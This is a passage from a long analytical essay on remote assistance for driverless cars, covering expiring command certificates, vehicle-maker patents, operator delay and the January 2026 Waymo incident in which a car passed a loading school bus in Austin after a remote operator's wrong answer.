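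Experienced operators still want to be able to drive when they can choose their own commands. *Devising a High-Level Command Language for the Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a study in which 17 people, most with extensive experience of operating ground vehicles remotely, watched simulated clips of stuck vehicles and said which commands they would use. Each person saw nine clips from a set of ten. The study aimed to find commands that would make manual driving unnecessary, but "take manual control" was the most frequent answer, with 72 mentions. "Continue" had 51, "reroute" 45 and "pull over" 41. If nobody named manual control twice for the same clip, it came up in nearly half of the 153 viewings.

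Habit probably explains some of this, since many participants had learned on a steering wheel or joystick. But a few said in follow-up interviews that separate commands cannot handle some situations.

The follow-up with seven of the participants found problems with the simple commands too. Five were reluctant to offer "continue" for a car facing a fallen tree, and most thought it too risky for joining heavy traffic. "Progress slowly" was ambiguous because it did not specify when the car would stop. One participant proposed defining it as moving half a metre and then stopping. The researchers' interface already shows only the commands that suit the reason for the request, but the objections to "continue" show that designers can still include a dangerous command.

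### Stranded vehicles

The narrower the tools, the more often a vehicle stays where it is. Suppose approvals and advice resolve 980 of every 1,000 requests. Without any way to move the car remotely, the other 20 vehicles wait for a crew. With direct control, operators might free 15 of them, at the risk of hitting something each time. Moving a vehicle remotely reduces harm when

*p*ₘ*H*ₘ < *p*ₛ*H*ₛ

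where *p*ₘ is the chance that the move ends in a collision and *H*ₘ is the average harm of such a collision. On the other side, *p*ₛ is the chance that the stranded vehicle causes an accident before the crew arrives, and *H*ₛ is the harm of that accident.

The expected harm of leaving a car stopped on a motorway can be large. If one in 500 cars left in a fast lane were hit, and such a crash did 1,000 times the harm of a low-speed scrape, the expected harm of leaving the car there would equal two scrapes. Moving it would be worthwhile even if every move caused one scrape. At the end of a residential street, almost nothing is likely to hit the car, so waiting mostly wastes time and money. A car stopped there could still block an ambulance, which is a reason to check the particular street before taking control.

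By this reasoning, Waymo has put its tool in the right place. Tesla similarly justifies direct control as a way to rescue a car in a compromising position, but its accounts of the crashes mostly describe cars that were stuck rather than in evident danger. A safety monitor was aboard in the two crashes at 8 and 9 mph. If the monitor was behind the wheel, as Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports, the monitor could have driven instead, with a direct view of the fence.

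Tesla could keep most of the benefit with a weaker tool. The Houston, Dallas and August Austin cars were all moving at walking pace or slower, so a cap of 2 mph would have hindered those operators little. The car could move half a metre per command and stop for any object that the operator had not specifically examined. It would still have hit the hidden stump, but gently. If the connection failed, the car could travel no further than the rest of its half metre.

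## Time-limited commands: permissions that lapse

A half-metre step limits how far a car can travel on a mistaken command, but the car could still take that step long after the operator looked at the scene. A time-limited command prevents this because the operator's permission expires at a deadline.

The deadline matters even when the operator has made no mistake. *LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of answers that arrive late, lists eight questions a car might ask, such as whether it can pass a parked truck now, or enter a junction before a pedestrian reaches the crossing. For each question, it gives the right answer at the time of asking and after a delay. All eight answers change from some form of "go" to some form of "wait". The opposite change also happens in traffic, but an outdated "wait" mostly just delays the car.

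Some answers go out of date much faster than others. As a rough model, suppose the relevant fact changes at random, on average once every *T* seconds. The chance that an answer is still right when the evidence behind it is *a* seconds old is

*p* = e^(−*a*/*T*)

If an officer directing traffic changes signals every 10 seconds on average, an operator's answer based on a 4.5-second-old image has a 64 per cent chance of still being right. If double-parked lorries drive off after 10 minutes on average, an answer about a lorry based on an equally old image has a 99 per cent chance. These figures assume that changes happen at random times, and real officers are more regular, but the gap is large enough that the two cases need different time limits.

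A lifetime is mainly useful for changes that the car's own check misses, like the officer's new signal.

### What a command certificate carries

A command certificate is an authenticated message that permits a particular vehicle to take a particular action within stated limits until a stated time. Each field below is included because it prevents a failure, and the fields are not based on any one company's format. The example is the car waiting behind a double-parked lorry.

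| Field | Example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Operator 17, certified to approve paths | An intruder or an untrained employee could send the command |
| Vehicle | Car 204 | A different car could act on it |
| Action | Cross the solid line to pass the stationary lorry | The car could use the permission for another manoeuvre |
| Area or distance | The next 40 metres | The car could cross the line again further on |
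| Speed limit | 5 metres per second (about 11 mph) | The car could pass too fast to stop for someone stepping out |
| Time of the evidence | 14:03:10, by the car's clock | The car could not tell how old the operator's view was |
| Expiry | 14:03:20, by the car's clock | The car could set off after the scene had changed |

The message also needs a number that ties it to one request. A digital signature should cover all the fields, so that any change to the expiry time makes the signature invalid.

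A sensible order of checks discards bad messages early and leaves the hardest judgement until last:

1. The signature is valid, and the issuer may approve this kind of action.
2. The message names this car and answers a request that is still open, and the car has not already used it.
3. The permission has not expired.
4. The car is inside the permitted area, and the action and speed stay within limits that no operator can change.
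5. The car's own sensors show that the manoeuvre is safe now.

If any check fails, the car does not set off. It should check the time again just before it moves, because planning the manoeuvre also takes time. While driving, it keeps checking its position, speed and surroundings.

The check for an open request matters because Waymo's cars resolve most requests before an operator replies, so an answer may reach a car that has already driven on and stopped behind a different lorry.

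A message can pass the first four checks and still be wrong. If the operator mistook a solid object for an empty bag, the answer was wrong from the start, so a short lifetime does not help.

### Proof of identity is not enough

Companies already use another kind of certificate, which authenticates the two ends of a connection. May Mobility requires "mutual TLS certificate authentication" for connections to its vehicles. TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. In its mutual form, each end presents a certificate, a signed file that ties a name to a cryptographic key. Waymo also encrypts its traffic over a mutually authenticated connection.

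An identity certificate lets the car confirm that it is connected to the company's system, and the encrypted connection prevents outsiders from altering messages. Neither records what the operator saw or when. The certificates have expiry dates too, but these apply to the key and are often months away. An approval to cross the line would still pass the identity check ten minutes later, when the lorry might be moving.

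An identity certificate covers only part of the first check in the list above. It is like a passport, which shows who someone is, while a command certificate is closer to a boarding pass, which also names the flight and the date.

### Counting from the camera or from the click

In the earlier example of an overseas Waymo operator, the camera footage was 4.5 seconds old when the car received the answer, and the operator's thinking took up 4 of those seconds. If permissions lapse 10 seconds after the camera recorded the scene, the car has 5.5 seconds left to set off.

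A cyclist is in the way, so the car waits. The cyclist clears the path 6 seconds after the answer arrives, but the permission expired half a second earlier. The car has to send a new request with new images.

If the designers had started the same 10 seconds at the operator's click, the car would have set off:

| Event | Seconds since the camera recorded the scene | Time left, counted from the camera | Time left, counted from the click |
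|---|---|---|---|
| Image reaches the operator | 0.25 | 9.75 | Not yet started |
| Operator clicks | 4.25 | 5.75 | 10 |
| Reply reaches the car | 4.5 | 5.5 | 9.75 |
| Cyclist clears the path | 10.5 | Expired | 3.75 |

Starting the timer at the operator's click leaves out the image delay and the time the operator spends deciding. If this operator had studied the picture for 20 seconds, the car would still have received a permission with 9.75 seconds left, based on an image already 20.5 seconds old. If the timer had started when the camera captured the image, the permission would have expired before the operator clicked.

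The new request makes the car wait at least another 4.5 seconds and requires an operator to look again. In this case the operator will probably give the same answer, because the lorry hasn't moved, but the car cannot predict that if it was unable to interpret the lorry in the first place.

### When a permission runs out in motion

A stationary car can obey an expired permission by doing nothing. A moving car needs room to stop, so the distance it still has permission to travel must be at least

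*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

where *v* is its speed, *t* is the time its software and brakes take to respond, and *a* is its braking rate. At 2 metres per second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the car travels 1 metre before the brakes act and 1 metre while braking. It therefore has to begin stopping when 2 metres of its permission remain. At twice the speed it would need 6 metres, three times as much.

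Stopping also takes *t* + *v*/*a* seconds, or 1.5 seconds at 2 metres per second. If the car has 5.5 seconds left and must be stationary when they run out, it can drive for 4 seconds before it starts to stop. It covers about 10 metres in total, including the stop.

Stopping after ten metres might leave the car beside the lorry, on the wrong side of the road. The car should therefore have to start this manoeuvre before the permission expires, but not finish it by then. Once the car has pulled out, the distance limit and its own sensors govern the rest of the manoeuvre. A deadline for finishing suits a car that creeps forward in its own lane, where it can stop at any point without making matters worse.

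### General Motors' half-second test

*Micro-Authorization of Remote Assistance for an Autonomous Vehicle* is a patent owned by GM Global Technology Operations, part of General Motors. GM applied for it in December 2018 and received it on 7 September 2021. Its inventors, Gross, Pierce and colleagues (2021), begin with the problem of cars that stop for "phantom objects", such as steam from a sewer vent or the reflection of a traffic cone in a puddle. The car cannot confirm that the object is harmless, so it might stay stopped for a long time.

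When the car detects such an object, its software activates a constraint, a rule that blocks it from moving. The car sends a signal with a timestamp, and the operator looks at the video. If the operator decides that the object is a phantom, the remote computer sends back an instruction to lift the block, a distance to travel, and a copy of the car's timestamp. The car moves only if the time between that timestamp and the instruction's arrival is below a threshold. The patent suggests half a second.

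The step is short, at most 1.5 metres in the patent's examples. The car stops at the end of it, the block returns, and the car needs a new authorisation for the next step. If no reply comes, the car stays where it is. If the reply is too slow, the system warns the operator that the car will reject commands until the delay falls.

The short step also limits speed. With the braking figures above, a car travelling faster than about 1.6 metres per second could not stop within 1.5 metres. The true limit is lower because the car starts from a standstill and uses part of that distance to accelerate.

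The half-second threshold is difficult to interpret. The patent defines latency as the time between the car sending its signal and receiving the reply, and it mentions a slow operator as one cause of "stale instructions". Taken literally, this definition would give the operator less than half a second to examine the video and click. Under a more practical reading, the car would send timestamps continuously and each reply would carry a recent one. The patent partly supports this reading, because an operator can wait for the delay to fall and then proceed.

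However, that version of the test measures the connection delay but not the operator's thinking time. An operator who studied the scene, looked away for 10 seconds and then clicked would pass. To count thinking time, the reply would have to carry the timestamp of the image on which the operator based the decision. On Waymo's median figures, a continuous test would reject a typical reply from the Philippines, with a round trip of exactly 0.5 seconds, and accept one from an American centre, at 0.3 seconds, possibly even if the American operator had been inattentive.

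GM's patent also covers more than this procedure. Two of its three independent claims require the delay check. The third covers a car that detects an object, stops, and moves a set distance when a remote computer signals that the object is a phantom, with no check on delay. In another claim, the reply can include steering or propulsion commands, which may come from a remote steering wheel or pedal, according to the description. A car could therefore use much of GM's invention without a time limit, or as part of remote driving.

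Gross and colleagues also describe a permission that does not lapse. The car may keep the block lifted for a particular area, so that the same steam does not stop it again. This reduces the number of requests, but a car that mistook a person for the steam would no longer have a reason to stop. A later application under the same title, by Gross, Langor and colleagues (2021), shows that GM was still pursuing the idea in December of that year.

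### Other ways to end a permission

Argo AI, a self-driving company that has since closed, patented a way to help cars stuck among pedestrians (*Method and system for switching between local and remote guidance instructions*). A car may be unable to move through a crowd while keeping its usual distance from everyone. If it has stopped for more than about 7 seconds without a reason it recognises, such as a red light, it sends an operator a request for help. The operator can switch it into a temporary mode in which it drives more slowly but may pass people at about half the distance normally required.

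The mode can end after a set time or distance, when the operator cancels it, or when the connection drops. Ending the mode is especially important because this permission loosens the car's own safety check, which most advice does not change. A car that stayed in this mode by accident would keep driving too close to people after it had left the crowd.

*Route Traversal Using Remote Vehicle Assistance*, an American patent application published on 9 October 2025, takes nearly the opposite approach to time. The car stops somewhere safe before requesting help. The operator replies with a complete path, divided into segments of a set length or travel time. Before each segment, the car checks that it can safely drive the segment and stop at the end. When choosing where to stop, it can account for the speed of traffic, the chance of a collision there, and whether other vehicles could get past.

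If the next segment fails the check, the car stays at its last stopping place and tries again. After a set period without progress, it sends another request. If the operator's connection drops after the car has received the whole path, the car can continue without the connection.

The application calls the operator's message "time-insensitive", on the grounds that each segment takes the car from one safe state to another, so the age of the path doesn't matter. That reasoning holds for anything the car can recheck itself. For example, a path round a builder's skip may stay good all day, and the car can see whether someone has since parked in it. It doesn't hold for an officer's signal, which the car could not interpret when it asked for help and still cannot interpret three segments later. The timer for repeat requests doesn't help there, because it runs only while the car is stuck, and a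 car that finds each segment clear never asks again.

Segments and expiry times would work well together. Segments give the car somewhere to stop, and an expiry time sets the point after which the operator's judgement is too old for the car to start another segment.

Nissan North America and Renault (2021) describe a related method in *Safety-Assured Remote Driving for Autonomous Vehicles*. The operator creates a path by moving a virtual vehicle across a map, and the system extends that path beyond the virtual vehicle to a stopping location.

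Patents and applications show what companies thought worth protecting. They don't show that any car on the road works this way.

### Clock errors and repeated messages

A permission can expire at the wrong time if the operations centre's clock and the car's clock differ. Suppose the centre sets the expiry time by its own clock, which is 2 seconds ahead of the car's. The car would then treat a 10-second permission as valid for 12 seconds. If the centre's clock were 2 seconds behind, a car that should have had 5.5 seconds would get only 3.5.

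GM's copied timestamp avoids this problem because the car compares two readings of its own clock and doesn't use the centre's. Only the drift of the car's clock during the exchange matters, and a clock that gains 4 seconds a day gains less than a thousandth of a second in 10 seconds.

The car's clock can still jump when it synchronises with satellites or the mobile network. Designers can keep these jumps from affecting permissions by timing each permission with a counter that only runs forwards. If the computer restarts, the counter may start again from zero, so the car should discard every permission it held.

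Choosing which image's timestamp to use is harder. When the video freezes, the operator may be looking at a picture several seconds old while newer data arrives in the background, so the timestamp has to come from the picture on the screen. Waymo's operators can rewind the video, so the last picture displayed may not be the one they based their decision on. The cautious choice is to use the timestamp of the oldest image needed for the decision.

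An intruder who can't forge a signature might still record a genuine approval and send it again, and its signature would remain valid. The expiry limits this attack to the few seconds before the approval lapses. Giving each approval a number that the car accepts only once prevents the attack entirely.

Most repeated commands would probably be accidental. If the connection drops after the operator clicks, the company's software may get no confirmation that the command arrived, and may send it again. Repeating "the lorry is parked" does no harm, but two copies of "move forward 1.5 metres" would take the car 3 metres, twice as far as the operator checked.

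### Showing operators the effect of delay

A system could help operators give answers that will still be right when they arrive, instead of discarding late ones. Xie and colleagues, including researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and Bosch, designed a display for this. The car predicts where nearby road users will be after the expected delay and colours the operator's overhead view by the risk of a collision then. The red areas spread as the delay grows.

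They count an action as safe enough if

*S*(*a*, *τ*) > 1 − *λ*

Here *S* is the probability that action *a* causes no collision when it takes effect after a delay of *τ*, and *λ* is the risk the designers accept. The delay includes network latency and the time the operator takes to think.

They tested the idea in CARLA, a driving simulator, using three conflicts with one other vehicle: a merge, a right turn and a left turn. They planned 100 runs for each combination of conflict, method and delay, with random starting positions and speeds. A program played the operator, and no people took part. The program refused permission when the predicted chance of a collision exceeded 0.3. In the comparison condition, it judged the current scene as if its answer would take effect at once.

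| Manoeuvre | Delay | Collisions, ignoring delay | Collisions, allowing for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 200 ms | 100% | 16% |
| Merge | 300 ms | 100% | 37% |
| Merge | 400 ms | 100% | 66% |
| Right turn | 200 ms | 80.8% | 9% |
| Right turn | 300 ms | 82.8% | 34% |
| Right turn | 400 ms | 97.3% | 72.8% |
| Left turn | 200 ms | 46% | 12% |
| Left turn | 300 ms | 49% | 16.3% |
| Left turn | 400 ms | 53.8% | 37.1% |

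According to the paper's summary, collisions fell by a factor of more than eight, but that figure comes from the right turn at 200 ms. At 400 ms, they fell by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.5. The left-turn figures of 46 and 49 per cent also appear to be swapped, since the improvement ratios printed beside them fit only in the reverse order.

These collision rates do not describe robotaxis. The simulated car followed a fixed route, and a 100 per cent collision rate suggests that it had no emergency braking. The experiment is therefore closer to remote supervision of a car that cannot avoid collisions on its own than to advising an automated driving system.

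The delays were also far shorter than a person needs to answer a question. At 400 ms, between a third and almost three-quarters of the runs ended in a collision even when the system allowed for delay, and the operator in the earlier example took ten times as long just to think. Xie and colleagues drew risk maps for delays of up to 2.5 seconds, but they did not report collision tests at delays that long or test whether real operators would understand the maps.

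Prediction may help with short delays, but commands still need a deadline. The system's planner rejects outdated commands, such as a waypoint the car has already passed. That check depends on the car's position, so it would not reject an old approval for a path that is still ahead.

### Choosing a lifetime

The model of ageing answers gives a first estimate. To keep the chance that an answer has gone out of date below *ε*, the lifetime must be no longer than

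*L* = −*T* ln(1 − *ε*)

With *ε* at 5 per cent, a permission that depends on the lorry, which stays for 10 minutes on average, can last about 31 seconds. One that depends on the officer, who changes signals every 10 seconds, can last only about half a second, and no operator can look, decide and reply in that time.

When an officer is directing traffic, designers would do better to have the remote operator tell the vehicle which street the officer is sending traffic into, rather than whether it may go now. Permission to go expires almost at once, but the choice of street may stay valid for an hour. The advice in Aurora's traffic-guard example goes out of date slowly because the vehicle chooses when to go. This works only where the vehicle can determine when to go without help.

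Alternatively, the operator could watch live video and keep renewing a very short permission, for instance by holding down a key. If the video and the renewals each take 0.25 seconds to arrive and the operator reacts to a change within a second, the car acts on a judgement of the scene as it was about 1.5 seconds earlier. But the operator must watch continuously and release the key in time to prevent an accident. BSI's definition of remote assistance excludes such immediate safety-critical intervention, and Aurora rejected remote driving partly because people's attention lapses.

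Short lifetimes also create work for operators. If a share *q* of permissions expires before the car can use them, each problem takes an average of 1/(1 − *q*) requests. Operators therefore handle 11 per cent more requests if 10 per cent of permissions expire, and twice as many if half do. The extra requests lengthen the queue, so more permissions expire, which produces still more requests. As a result, a lifetime that works when few cars need help could leave much of a fleet waiting at busy times.

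In the German Aerospace Center's experiment, participants needed about 40 seconds in total to accept a request and give clearance. If they had worked from a picture taken when the car asked, a 10-second permission would typically have expired before they finished. The car can avoid part of this problem by sending new images when an operator opens the request, so that time in the queue does not count towards the limit. Designers should set lifetimes from the measured answering times of trained operators, including the slow ones.

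Some permissions might have no workable lifetime. If the longest safe lifetime is shorter than the time a person needs to answer, the operator should not be able to grant the permission, and the car has to wait, take another route or get help on site.

### What companies have disclosed

May Mobility told Markey that its system enforces controls to "prevent the execution of expired or unauthorized commands". It did not say how long commands stay valid, when that period starts, or what a vehicle does if a permission expires while it is moving. The statement comes right after the reference to TLS certificates in a passage about cybersecurity, so it may describe protection against old messages sent by an intruder. If so, the lifetimes may be too long to stop a vehicle from acting on a genuine operator's answer about a gap in traffic after the gap has closed.

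The letters from Aurora, Motional, Nuro, Tesla and Waymo don't specify how long a command stays valid. Aurora's 2019 article doesn't describe expiring commands either. The companies may well use time limits without having published them.

What they do describe is mostly the vehicle's own check of the present scene, which has the same weakness as the segmented path.

Several companies, including Tesla, also respond to a poor or lost connection. A Motional car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre if the connection fails while an operator is helping. Waymo instructs its operators to escalate when latency becomes significant, and its cars look for a place to pull over if they cannot keep a stable connection. Even when the connection is excellent, a command can be based on an outdated judgement, because the operator may cause the delay.

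An outside tester could learn more from two trials at a closed site. In the first, the tester would delay a valid approval in transit until just after its stated lifetime and see whether the vehicle moved. In the second, the operator would wait until the image was older than that lifetime before clicking, and the approval would then travel at normal speed. If the vehicle stayed still in the first trial but moved in the second, the approval's lifetime would be measured from the click.

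## The Austin school bus: a wrong answer that the vehicle accepted

Expiry times catch outdated answers but not answers that were wrong when given. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent a remote operator a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The operator answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop signs were still out. There was no crash. Investigators published both the question and the answer, which companies normally keep private, so outsiders can examine the case closely.

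### Six vehicles on East Oltorf Street

The investigators work for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that looks into accidents and recommends changes but cannot enforce them. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, places the event at about 7:55 in the morning, in daylight on a dry road. The westbound bus had stopped in the right-hand lane with its red lights flashing and both its stop arms (hinged stop signs that swing out from the driver's side) extended. The street has two lanes in each direction and a turning lane between them but no divider, so oncoming drivers must stop too.

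An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. The NTSB then lists these events:

1. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
2. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. A fourth car passed, in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right.
4. An operator in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
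5. The Waymo car drove past the bus, and the car behind it did the same.

Six vehicles therefore passed the bus, five of them presumably with human drivers. The NTSB does not give times for these steps or make clear whether all three westbound cars had passed before the robotaxi sent its prompt. Shepardson reported for Reuters, in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, that the passing traffic led the robotaxi to ask. The NTSB does not say that the traffic caused the request. If Shepardson is right, the operator was looking at the same misleading traffic that had lowered the software's confidence in its decision to stop.

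### The recall and the passings that followed

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months, and the company attributes many of those cases to its software. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, when a car stopped for a bus and then drove round the front of it, close to children who were getting off. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October. By 24 November, the Austin school district had documented 19 passings. That day, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it planned a recall.

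Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 cars on 10 December. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to a software release of 20 August, which changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The cars also have a feature that keeps them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and set off again to clear the way. Waymo linked 12 citations, dated between 25 September and 14 November, to this fault. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a software update that gives priority to staying still.

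The recall report does not mention remote operators. In the cases it covers, the car's own software prompted it to leave, whereas in January a person did. In all of these cases, the car had already stopped or begun to stop, and the stop was then cancelled too easily.

The recall does not account for every incident in the autumn either. Waymo connects 12 citations with the fault, but there were 19 incidents in Austin, so at least seven either had another cause or did not lead to one of those citations.

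It is also doubtful that the update solved the problem. The school district counted five incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software (Carrier Management, 2025). Some of those cars may not yet have received the update, which took until 17 November to reach the whole fleet. That cannot explain another passing on 1 December, described in a Reuters report held by the AI Incident Database. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) puts the district's count at 23 by late January. The NTSB later added a passing on 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*.

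In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The public counts don't show a majority after the update, since Austin had 19 incidents by late November and only four more by late January. NHTSA must know of incidents that the school districts have not publicised, or count them differently. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on NHTSA's filing, says the agency keeps the total confidential. Nobody has published how many of the later incidents involved a remote operator, so it is impossible to tell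 whether the wrong answer on 12 January was rare.

The NTSB's investigation is still open. It could take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, which would put the final report in early 2027. The NTSB has established that an operator gave a wrong answer and that the car then drove on, but it has not determined the probable cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) is premature.

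### Why the car did not refuse

A vehicle can refuse guidance on three different grounds, and each requires it to know something for itself.

| Ground for refusal | What the vehicle must know | On 12 January |
|---|---|---|
| Physical danger | Where nearby objects are and how they are moving | The lane ahead was apparently clear |
| A traffic rule | The rule, and the fact that makes it apply | The rule applies only when the signals are active, which the operator denied |
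| A disputed fact | Enough evidence of its own to outweigh the operator's | The car had asked a person about that very fact |

The first ground works well for a cyclist who is about to cross the car's path. A school bus is different because the law makes drivers stop for a child nobody can see yet. Until the child steps out, the car's sensors have no object to measure, so a check on distances will find the road clear.

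Good sensors and brakes only partly make up for this. Eleven days after the Austin event, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Blad quotes Waymo's account that the car detected the child at once and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. She had minor injuries. Waymo's model suggests that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, so the car may have done well. But a driver who stays behind a school bus's stop arm doesn't have to rely on braking in time when a child runs out.

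The second ground failed because the operator denied the fact that made the traffic rule apply. If the operator had instead told the car to pass a school bus with its arms out, the car could have refused on the basis of the rule alone. A false statement of fact can therefore bypass a safeguard that would stop an improper instruction.

A little probability shows how weak the third ground was. Let *p* be the car's estimate, before it asks, that the signals are active. Let *m* be the chance that an operator misses active signals and answers "No", and *f* the chance that an operator answers "Yes" when there are none. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active after all is

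*P* = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

Suppose that operators make each kind of mistake 2 per cent of the time. If the car puts the chance that the correct answer is "Yes" at 50 per cent before it asks, a "No" lowers that chance to 2 per cent, and the car has almost no reason to doubt the operator. If it starts at 99 per cent, the chance is still about 67 per cent after a "No", and the car should treat the answer as probably wrong. But a car that was 99 per cent sure would probably not have asked.

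However, the car needs more certainty to drive on than it needs to accept that the operator is probably right. If passing a loading school bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should leave only when the chance of active signals is below about 0.1 per cent. At 2 per cent it should stay where it is. A right to reject is badly suited to this situation, because it has the car check for a reason to distrust the answer rather than for sufficient reason to move.

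### Why the operator may have said no

Markey's office asked whether the operator held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The operator was in Michigan, so the event is not evidence against overseas staff, and both questions are more relevant to Waymo's operators in the Philippines. The NTSB has not said whether the operator had a US licence, but the office's complaint about foreign licences concerns the half of the workforce based overseas.

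A licence shows that someone knows the rules, but the operator was asked whether the signals were on, which is a question of fact. Not knowing the rules could still have contributed. Some US states do not require oncoming drivers to stop on roads as wide as East Oltorf Street, and an operator who had learned that rule might have answered whether the car had to stop instead. That is speculation, and nothing in the NTSB's account supports it.

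Network delay is an unlikely cause. The bus's arms were still out when the car passed, so the right answer did not change while the reply was in transit. An old picture would explain the mistake only if it was taken before the arms came out, for instance because the video had frozen.

A poor picture is a more plausible explanation. The westbound cars passed between the Waymo and the bus, and any of them could have briefly hidden the signals. Strobing lamps are also dark part of the time, so the lights may seem to be off in a single frame. Waymo evidently considers lights a difficulty, as Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that it met the school district in December to discuss collecting data on light patterns. The district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars, and then recorded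 "another two or three violations", according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

On the other hand, the weather was clear, and the stop arms were on the side of the bus nearer the Waymo. Waymo's operators can also rewind the video. A recording of the operator's screen would probably settle the matter, but none is public.

The prompt was flawed because it combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off, and the NTSB does not say which the operator meant. The operator also wasn't asked whether the car should set off, and so may not have realised that "No" would let it go ahead. The wording wasn't leading in the usual sense, since mentioning active signals invites a "yes" if anything.

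The operator's expectations may also have mattered. Waymo has not published how often the correct answer to this prompt is "Yes", but if it were one time in 50, an operator who always answered "No" would be right 98 per cent of the time and would soon come to expect that answer. The passing traffic would have strengthened that expectation, because drivers normally stop for a loading bus and four had just driven past this one.

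Haste remains possible, but the NTSB has not published how long the operator took or how many requests were waiting.

### Senator Markey's conclusion and Waymo's reply

All seven companies assured Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The office concluded that the Austin event "casts doubt on this assurance" and asked why the car had followed the unsafe guidance.

Waymo's own assurance was more guarded than the office's summary of it. In its letter of 17 February, Waymo wrote that the ADS "can also reject RA [remote assistance] suggestions if it deems it appropriate". The event does not contradict this statement, which leaves the decision to the ADS and does not guarantee that it will reject a wrong answer.

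Markey's office is therefore right about advice on facts and the traffic rules that depend on them. The event has no bearing on whether a car would refuse to hit something it can see. It involved one car from one company, so it is weak evidence about the other six companies. However, none of them has published anything showing that its vehicles could have caught the same mistake.

Waymo wrote its letter five weeks after the event and two weeks before the NTSB made the event public. According to School Bus Fleet, a Waymo spokesperson responded to the NTSB's account by telling the television station KXAN that the company appreciated the agency's work and would remain "a committed and collaborative party to the investigation". In that reply, the spokesperson did not address why the operator was wrong or why the car accepted the answer.

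Waymo's broader defence is that its cars do better around school buses than people do. In January its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said that the cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses a week and that none of the incidents had involved a collision. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, estimates that Waymo's record of school-bus violations is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers', but calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure. Settling the question would require comparing violations per encounter for Waymo's cars and for human drivers. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many times each car has met a stopped school bus, which would supply Waymo's half of that comparison.

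### Ways to keep the car still

On 3 December 2025, almost six weeks before the event, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked what criteria the car or a remote operator uses to decide that the car may proceed despite a stopped school bus. Under a cautious default, a car that had stopped for what may be a loading school bus would stay until it detected the arms folding in or the bus driving away. One person's "No" could not release it, though an operator could still extend the stop. In the Austin case, such a car would have waited for the children to board, which usually takes well under a minute.

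The default fails when the car has mistaken something else for a loading bus, or when a bus has broken down with its arms out. The car might then wait indefinitely in a traffic lane, where another vehicle could run into it. Designers therefore need to give people a way to release the car that takes more than a single click.

A second operator could provide that. With the error rates used above, two independent answers of "No" reduce the chance of active signals from 50 per cent to about 0.04 per cent, which is below the 0.1 per cent threshold. But if the second operator repeats half of the first one's mistakes, perhaps because a passing car blocks the view in the image they both see, the chance is about 1 per cent and the driverless car should stay where it is. The second operator should therefore see new images and should not see the first operator's answer.

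The extra work would be modest. Even if Waymo's cars met 5,000 school buses a week and every one required a second opinion, its operators would handle about 7 per cent more requests, based on the lower of the two illustrative workloads given earlier, 70,000 requests a week.

Asking again while the arms are out has a similar effect and gives traffic time to stop blocking the view. The car could repeat the question whenever, after a "No", it still estimated a high probability that the signals were active. This would not help if the software had missed the arms altogether, and the same operator might give the same answer again.

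Waymo could also show operators the car's estimate, for example that it has probably detected a stop arm. This would warn an operator who was about to contradict good evidence. But operators may defer to the estimate, and the car contacts them partly because its estimate may be wrong. It would be safer to collect the operator's answer first and show the estimate only if the two differ. The operator could then replay the video before confirming. Waymo already shows operators a reconstruction of what the car has detected, but the NTSB has not said what this operator saw.

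The prompt would be easy to change. Waymo could ask separately whether the vehicle is a school bus, whether red lights are flashing and whether a stop arm is out, and tell the operator that the car may leave if all the answers are "No". An operator who had misread the lights would then also have to check for a stop arm.

In November, the school district had asked Waymo to suspend its service while children were travelling to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that Waymo refused because it believed its software update was sufficient. A suspension would have kept the car off East Oltorf Street at 7:55 on a Monday morning, but Waymo would have lost the rides it provides in those hours. Koopman mentions two less drastic measures, putting safety drivers in the cars or using live positions from bus-tracking apps to steer the cars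 away from buses.

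## San Francisco, Austin and Cruise: when stopping or pulling over is not safe

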